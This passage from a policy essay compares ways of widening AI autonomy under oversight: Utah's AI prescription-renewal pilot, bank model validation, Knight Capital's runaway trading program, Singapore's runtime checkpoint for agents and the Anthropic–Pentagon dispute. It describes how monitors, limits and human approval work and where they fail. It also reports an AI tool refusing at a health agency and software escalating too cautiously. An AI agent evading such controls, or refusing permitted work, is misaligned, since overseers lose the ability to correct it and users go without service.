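The 97% figure overstates agreement. Second doctors looked only at renewals that the first had queried, so their opinions could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If they had also reviewed some of the renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have queried a few. The 91% figure is a fairer measure, though 100% isn't a realistic expectation because doctors disagree with each other too. According to the state's slides for the medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but the slides give no figures. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's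 *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish both rates side by side. If the state applied Legion's 98% threshold to Doctronic and measured agreement in the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would pass.

Doctronic's physicians did the reviews, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the published accounts don't give its size. If it were 100 requests, the recommendations that neither doctor accepted would involve two patients. The state has started an independent review of the data. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase 1, with doctors approving every order. The agreement runs to October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

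Even an impartial reviewer would have worked from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and Surescripts had no record of it, the doctor would have approved the renewal along with the software, and the case would count as agreement. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure what share of unsafe renewals get caught. The state could estimate that share by comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

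Other evidence on safety is thin but mildly reassuring. According to the state's page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident after about three months. Doctronic analysed the cases in which doctors disagreed with its system and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards would protect ordinary users. The state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

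These results support one part of the case for widening autonomy in steps. In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. On actual renewals, the first reviewer agreed with Doctronic 91% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but only the second comes from the task Doctronic wanted to take over.

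The company's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates too cautiously. The state says it is in no rush. A looser system would renew some prescriptions that now go to doctors, and the existing record would be that of a slightly different system. Under a stepwise approach, the affected drugs should then return to full review.

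### What the doctors object to

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They mainly argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone must reassess the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

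State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that a doctor reviews every refill in phase 1, so the pilot already meets the standard of care. That answers the objection only for phase 1, but the Board was worried about a system that renews prescriptions by itself. For the later phases, the officials promised only that Doctronic must first show consistent safety and that they can cancel the pilot if it fails. They also invited the Board to review the agreement rates with them, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

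The state made a better reply in its May memorandum, which argued that ordinary renewals often involve much less reassessment than the Board described. In many practices, a covering clinician approves refill requests from a queue after a limited look at the patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The state was comparing the AI with renewals as they usually happen, rather than as the Board thought they should. That comparison seems right for a patient with no doctor. For a patient who has one, even a hurried renewal comes from a practice that holds her record and will see her again. The state also admits that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited.

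In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board's chair with its own concerns. It asked the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, made a different criticism in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to TechTarget's summary, she thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. The documents support her criticism. The state says that a licensed physician's name is on every order, so that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". Under the agreement, however, the licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with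 the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the doctor's signature carries much less professional risk than an English lawyer's signature on a skeleton argument.

Doctronic's terms of service also said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memorandum, four months into the pilot, state officials proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

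Mello also warns of scope creep, in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. The state can approve changes to the protocol in writing, after consulting the licensing division. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's wider programme had also grown by October 2026. Utah had pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Nolla's system starts new treatments, which Doctronic's may not do, though the state negotiated separate and tighter terms for Nolla rather than extending Doctronic's permission. But if each new pilot is to build on evidence from earlier ones, it's awkward that Doctronic was still in phase 1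 after seven months.

### The missing health record

Critics have also objected that Doctronic doesn't have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but the record may contain a recent kidney test, a new pregnancy, or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The state discusses this problem at length in its May memorandum and concedes that such information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

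The memorandum describes three options. The state could allow a renewal only if Doctronic had obtained the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend one or the other and note the reason if a patient declined. Or it could change nothing. Officials recommended the second option, because the first would exclude many of the patients without a regular doctor whom the pilot was meant to help. They argued that the stricter rule would add little safety, since the pilot already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and a doctor was checking every renewal.

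Neither reason is very persuasive. The memorandum itself gives metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant. It also proposes that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone must have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. Also, a doctor checks every renewal beforehand only in phase 1. A soft rule may be reasonable during that phase, but the state should reconsider it before any group of drugs moves to phase 2.

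The memorandum's drug-by-drug proposals are more convincing. For three drugs that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), the software would ask about bleeding, new interacting medicines and planned surgery before each refill, and any positive answer would send the case to a doctor. The patient would first get a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician's review twice a year. The state would forbid automatic renewal of short courses of steroids. Under these proposals, the software's authority depends on the task and the possible harm, and some drugs may never reach the last phase.

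### The federal test for reviewable advice

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software, but Congress exempted certain tools that support clinical decisions. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support keeps this condition. A tool that recommends a lower dose can meet it by showing the kidney result and guideline behind the recommendation, but would struggle to if it gave only the dose.

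This federal test resembles the lawyers' rule in that it exempts software from regulation partly because a qualified person can check it. But the test depends on whether the clinician could review the reasoning, and a doctor who approves sixty renewals without reading any of them still had that opportunity. In phase 1, Doctronic's doctors at least see the information behind each recommendation. From phase 2, the order takes effect before any doctor has seen it, so it's hard to see how the exemption could apply.

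The FDA has nevertheless left the matter to Utah. In January, according to Becker's Hospital Review, it told Politico that the issue was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that the FDA might keep deferring to the state, as federal authorities have over medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. For now, a company can move from phase 1 to phase 2 with only the state's approval. Operators elsewhere should not treat the FDA's restraint as a ruling that such systems are exempt.

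### How users widen autonomy on their own

Most people who give more authority to an AI agent have no regulator to set the steps. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how people use its coding agent. Users can approve each action the agent proposes or turn on automatic approval for all of them. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

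In the terms used for the clinic, many of these users moved from prior approval to live supervision. Their more frequent interruptions are encouraging, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably have interrupted less. But an interruption may only mean that the user changed her mind, and the figures don't show how many of the agent's errors users caught. They also don't show that experience caused the change, since people who were uneasy about the agent may have given up on it early.

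Phase 2 has no equivalent of the interruption, and Doctronic's reviewers also lack other advantages that a programmer has. She can often run the code to see whether it works and undo it if it doesn't, and she bears much of the harm from a mistake herself, so it is reasonable to let her decide how closely to watch. A wrong renewal harms the patient, who has no say in when Doctronic's doctors stop approving orders in advance.

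## The view that controls belong on the system, as in finance

A doctor in Utah could keep approving every prescription renewal indefinitely, because a patient can usually wait an hour for her tablets, but much of finance can't wait for a person to check each decision. A bank has to decide whether to block a card payment while the customer stands at the till, and a broker's software splits an order and sends the pieces to several exchanges before anyone could read the first one. People who hold the third view think an operator in this position should control the system rather than have someone check each output. The operator would validate the system before use, cap what it can do, monitor how its decisions turn out, and answer to a regulator for the results.

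Besides speed and volume, supporters cite errors that no one can see by checking outputs one at a time. A loan officer reviewing a single application can't tell that the bank's model has begun to underestimate defaults among self-employed borrowers, because the pattern appears only across thousands of loans. A statistician with the whole portfolio might find it in an afternoon. Individual review also costs money, and some reviewers catch far more errors than others. A spending cap works the same way on every payment, from the first of the day to the last. Banks controlled statistical models this way long before they were offered AI agents, so supporters can point to a working method.

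### How a bank checks a model

The American method goes back to SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2 to fit the controls more closely to each bank's risks, according to the cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A credit score counts as a model, but a fixed rule that blocks payments to a sanctioned account does not.

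Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which applicants for car loans will default. It records the model in an inventory of the models it is using or developing, with enough detail for someone to understand the risks. It then judges how much the model matters, based on its purpose and the size of the portfolio it affects. A model behind $2 billion of loans deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts queues at branches. The inventory also helps the bank find weaknesses that its models share. If the car-loan model and the mortgage model both assume that unemployment will stay below 6%, they may well fail in the same month.

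Next, validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits its purpose. They look at the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. They might object, for example, that the developers used only loans from years of low interest rates. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept that other evidence, such as a comparison with another model's results, may be more practical.

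The agencies expect this scrutiny to amount to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The experts need enough knowledge to find flaws, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to make someone act. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but has no power to delay the launch does not meet this standard. Unlike the solicitor at Haringey Law Centre, who deferred to the barrister, a bank's validator is expected to question the work under review.

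Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. For example, the model may have predicted that 600 of 20,000 borrowers would default within a year, when 900 did. If that gap exceeds the bank's threshold, the bank adjusts the model, recalibrates it or builds another. In the meantime it may apply an overlay, a correction to the model's output, such as raising every predicted default rate by half. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because customers and markets change.

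The bank also limits what staff may use the model for. Even an accurate model carries a high risk if someone applies it to the wrong job, so a bank that wants to use its car-loan model for mortgages should analyse the new use first. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should warn users about the limitations and either restrict the model or monitor it more closely.

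The guidance isn't binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models in an unsafe or unsound way. The third view depends on holding the firm to account, and since April 2026 American supervisors have had to do that without treating the guidance as a standard.

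### What American supervisors expect for agents

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model suggests another difficulty, because a language model that writes a letter or chooses the next step in a task doesn't produce a numerical estimate, so the bank has nothing obvious to compare with the default rate.

Under SR 26-2, a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative and agentic tools are not exempt from the expectations that apply to banks in general. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving each bank to work out what those expectations require of an agent.

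The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Agencies use such requests to gather views before deciding whether to make rules. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The FDIC has opened a separate and much broader consultation on how it examines banks' technology, and its document mentions agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

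Examiners from the three agencies have been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, and how the bank would shut one down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Khaleej Times article carrying Reuters reporting from October.

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for discussing AI with banks, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its main principle is that controls should depend on how much harm a system could do, however simple or advanced the technology is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners may consider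 how far an action can be reversed, how much the system does by itself, and what it has permission to access. The OCC's example is that a simple rule-following agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

For riskier uses, examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), banks should also consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the agent and reverse the harm.

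### Knight Capital and the purpose of hard limits

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of a simple program that had authority to send its orders to the market. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

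The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these out until it had bought or sold the full amount. In late July, Knight's technicians installed new code on the program's servers, but one technician missed the last of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and told the function when to stop, and it had never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending out small orders without stopping.

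Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Getting out of them cost over $460 million. The error also affected other investors, some of whom lost money and some of whom gained, because Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

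Knight's staff had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the disused function, but nobody had set up these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technicians then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused orders reaching those servers to set off the old function as well.

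Live supervision failed here. The people watching knew that something was wrong but not what, and the losses grew while they looked for the cause. A hard limit works even when nobody knows the cause. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. If the position had grown at a steady rate to its final size of about $6.65 billion, it would have passed $2 million within the first second.

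The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

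Knight had plenty of controls, but they came before the point where orders entered the faulty program. It had none immediately after, where comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the program malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but his signature did nothing to protect the market. Because of a drafting error that he failed to notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

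Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The settlement was under 3% of what the firm lost on the trades, so the trading loss was presumably the stronger incentive to install limits. That incentive is weaker when customers bear most of the loss from an error, so holding the firm to account matters more in those cases.

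### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

Singapore has gone further than the United States in writing down what it expects for AI agents. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly covered generative AI and agents. It asked institutions to keep an accurate inventory of their AI and to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Institutions should apply controls such as testing, human oversight and change management in proportion to that rating, under the proposal.

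The Authority issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Institutions have a year to meet the first part and two years to meet the rest, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much tighter control. An institution's inventory must name the people accountable for each system, and the institution remains accountable for AI that others built. The Authority plans to consult again in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

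A more specific proposal, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), came out on 3 July 2026. The Authority wrote the white paper with financial firms including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. It puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the execution of that decision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a forecast of it.

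Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the parts of the checkpoint. Suppose a company's treasury agent proposes to pay a supplier S$40,000. It submits a structured record of the proposed payment, the reason for it and the supporting evidence, such as the invoice. The checkpoint first confirms that the agent is on the institution's register, and stops if it isn't. It then looks up the rules that apply to the payment, which may come from the law, the bank's policies, the terms of the product or the customer's instructions.

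A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It might execute a payment automatically if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is under S$50,000. If the amount is unusual for that supplier, it might let the payment through but flag it for monitoring. If the supplier's bank details changed last week, it could escalate the payment to a person, who must approve it before any money moves. It would deny a payment to a sanctioned company. (The thresholds here are invented.) Whatever the outcome, the checkpoint records it, the proposed action and the rules applied in a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

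This design resolves the question Feng and colleagues left open. Under SAFR, the agent doesn't have to tell which of its actions need a signature, because people at the institution decide in advance and write their decisions into the rules. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the checkpoint to the banking practice of having a second person approve a transaction, except that code replaces that person. It also predicts that inspectors will eventually ask about SAFR, as they did with earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore. That may be right, but the Authority hasn't committed to it.

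A checkpoint in code can miss errors that a second person might catch. If the agent misreads an invoice for S$4,000 as S$40,000, the payment is still under the limit and still goes to an approved supplier. A colleague who knew the supplier might hesitate, but the checkpoint will stop the payment only if somebody has written a rule comparing it with the purchase order. A limit on each payment also wouldn't stop the agent from making the same payment 200 times, at a cost of S$8 million. Knight's losses also came from many small orders, and a cap on the total is the remedy in both cases.

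A checkpoint's effectiveness also depends on where it gets its information. Fintech News Singapore reports that an institution can have the agent write its own record before each action, or can install a gateway that intercepts the instructions an existing agent sends to other software. An agent that has misread an invoice will repeat the mistake in its record. A gateway receives the actual instruction, but it still needs an independent copy of the purchase order to detect a wrong amount. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others have contributed examples of SAFR in use, but the published accounts describe what the agents do and give no figures for how many wrong actions the checkpoints stopped or how many correct ones they blocked.

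### When the model changes and the output is prose

Validation provides evidence about the version tested. A bank might run a customer-service agent through 2,000 test conversations in March, and the vendor might then update the underlying model in June. The March results would then apply to a version the bank no longer uses. Even without an update, the same question can get different answers on different days. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its framework that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that vary in their answers or that change through updates, prompts or a third party's modifications.

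Defenders reply that banks have long used models that they didn't build and couldn't fully inspect. Under SR 26-2, they should still validate a vendor's model, learn what they can about its design, and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes. A bank could adapt this to agents by keeping a fixed set of test cases and running them all after every update, before the new version reaches customers. The vendor would have to give notice of updates and keep the old version running during the tests, terms that a small bank may not be able to negotiate. If an institution can't reduce the risk from a third party's AI to a level it accepts, Singapore's regulator expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the AI.

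Supporters of this view have a better reply, which is that a hard limit works even if the model changes. If the treasury agent can't pay more than S$50,000 at a time or S$500,000 in a day, the bank knows the most it can lose in a day, even if an update has made the agent much worse. This is convincing for payments and trades, where the bank can cap the size of the harm. It is less convincing for what an agent tells people. An agent can do serious damage in one sentence by telling a customer she needn't reply to a court summons, and a daily limit on how much it says wouldn't prevent that.

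An agent's prose is also hard to compare with outcomes. A bank can check whether a car loan defaulted, though only for applicants it accepted. A letter to a customer in arrears has no equivalent result, so the bank would have to sample the agent's letters and conversations and have qualified people grade them. Human reviewers would then still be needed, but to audit the system afterwards rather than to approve each message.

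Some of what an assistant tells customers is easier to check than the rest. The OCC's framework warns about invented statements on fees, rates, account status and policies, and treats them as a matter of consumer protection law. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists the suggested safeguards, including limits on what the system may tell customers automatically and verification where more is at stake. Software can compare a quoted overdraft fee with the bank's price list before the customer sees it, but it is much less able to judge whether an explanation of two mortgages steered the customer towards the wrong one.

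Controls on the system do make mistakes easier to correct afterwards. If a bank's AI agent misquotes a fee for three weeks, the bank can search its records for everyone who received the wrong figure. Scattered mistakes by forty call-centre workers would be far harder to trace. The OCC suggests that banks identify everyone affected, assess each customer's loss and have someone independent verify that the repayments are complete.

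### The reasons owed to a refused borrower

Suppose a bank's system assesses 10,000 loan applicants and is right about 96% of them. It refuses one woman because her credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. Monitoring will never catch this error, because one wrong refusal makes no visible difference to the average. The applicant is best placed to find it, provided somebody tells her about the missed payment.

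The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in an adverse action notice. The lender owes this duty to each applicant individually and can't discharge it by showing that its system is accurate on average.

A traditional scorecard adds or subtracts points for each factor, so a lender can explain a refusal by listing the factors that lost the applicant the most points. A language model that has read the applicant's whole file gives no such breakdown. Staff can ask it why it recommended refusal and will get a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer in the same way as any other text, so the factors it names may not be the ones that led to the recommendation. A notice with plausible but wrong reasons could be worse than none, because the applicant might spend a year paying down a card balance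 that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Legal 500 reports that the OCC's illustrative risk scoring includes whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the most critical of its four tiers and places AI-assisted underwriting one tier below.

Defenders of system-level controls answer that the decision can stay in a model that can produce reasons. The language model extracts the data from payslips and bank statements, a scorecard determines the outcome, and the notice gives the scorecard's reasons. The language model may still misread a payslip, but the applicant can see from the notice that the bank has her income wrong and can correct it. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans, and it loses little of the time a language model can save, because the slow part of underwriting is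 often the paperwork.

A bank that wants a language model to decide credit applications could test the reasons the model gives for a refusal. If the model cites a missed payment, the bank could remove it from the file and run the application again several times, since the answers may vary. If the refusal usually becomes an approval, the missed payment was at least part of the reason. The test is harder when several weaknesses combine, because removing any one of them may not change the decision.

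The bank could also let the system approve loans by itself and send every proposed refusal to an underwriter. That would protect the applicant if the underwriter decided the case from scratch. But if she received only a recommendation to refuse, without a reliable explanation, she would have to find the reasons in the file herself, which would amount to underwriting the loan by hand.

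## The view that some decisions must stay with people, as in defence and insurance denials

An underwriter who decides every proposed refusal from scratch uses up much of the time that the bank's software saved. Supporters of stepwise autonomy or system-level controls could let the bank end her review once it had shown that she prevented no errors. People who hold the fourth view think some decisions should stay with a person even then, usually citing decisions to kill someone or to refuse someone medical care.

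Supporters of this view think a patient who is refused cover is owed a decision by someone who has considered her case, could have decided it differently, and can be asked to explain and reconsider. They hold this even if the insurer's software is more accurate than its doctors, for example if 1% of the software's refusals are wrong, compared with 2% of the doctors'. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument about weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought that a person should make the decision to use lethal force and bear responsibility for each resulting death.

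Supporters also doubt that accuracy is the right measure for these decisions. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but nobody has a set of correct answers about what counts as excessive that could be used to score a machine. The same is partly true of deciding whether a frail 90-year-old woman needs two more weeks of rehabilitation. This is Benk and Sokol's objection to calibration, applied to decisions in which a mistake may be fatal.

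Another argument is that people can refuse. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that wants to watch millions of its citizens has until now needed thousands of officials willing to do it. Software that does their work removes the need for their cooperation.

One objection to the fourth view is that more accurate machines could save lives. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines without fear or anger might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If a machine would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, supporters of the fourth view have to justify the other five deaths to the families. They can answer that nobody has shown such a result in combat, but that answer would fail if someone did. To be consistent, they have to accept that keeping a person in charge of the decision may sometimes lead to more deaths. The argument that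 a person must answer for the decision seems easier to defend for refusals of care, because the patient is usually still alive to use the explanation.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy does not require a person to approve each lethal strike, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon issued the policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

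The directive sets no fixed level of human judgment. American officials have explained to other governments that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for two hours, knowing what it will attack and what else is there, may have exercised enough judgment even though nobody approved any particular strike.

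Most of the directive concerns how the Pentagon builds and approves weapons. Developers must test a system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend a base or crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

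So the directive doesn't prohibit any category of autonomous weapon, and because it is departmental policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. The 2023 text was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it by date in describing its agreement with the department. The directive allows weapons to operate under live supervision, or even without it, provided that people exercised judgment beforehand.

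### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These gaps help explain why Anthropic tried to write its own limits into a contract. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Throughout that time, the usage policy for defence work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

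In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March.

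Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, its main argument was reliability. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, quote its statement that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". A supporter of stepwise autonomy could say the same, and the argument would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. On surveillance, the company said that mass monitoring of Americans violates fundamental rights, which is the kind of reason the fourth view gives. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For instance, an agency might buy records on millions of people, far more than its staff could read, and have a model read them all.

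According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department objected to a supplier deciding the matter. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

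The Pentagon's case is also about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company, so it's hard to see why a vendor should be the one to answer for how the army fights. The weakness in the Pentagon's case is that a contract for all lawful uses would have covered autonomous weapons, whatever the department wanted at the time, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't prohibit them. Anthropic also had a modest answer to the charge that it held a veto: the department could buy from someone else. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude.

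The two sides also disagreed about how the limits could affect an active operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during one. That is a serious worry for any operator, because a tool that stops without warning can be as dangerous as one that errs. But the two limits were contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The refusals that the government cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them.

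The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though she noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation made under a different statute. Steptoe explains that the court read this statute as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, not bad intent. The court relied on the refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Amodei had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates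 to it.

That second ruling leaves the department free to exclude Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

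Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes cover much more than the two uses described in the California ruling. The article also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

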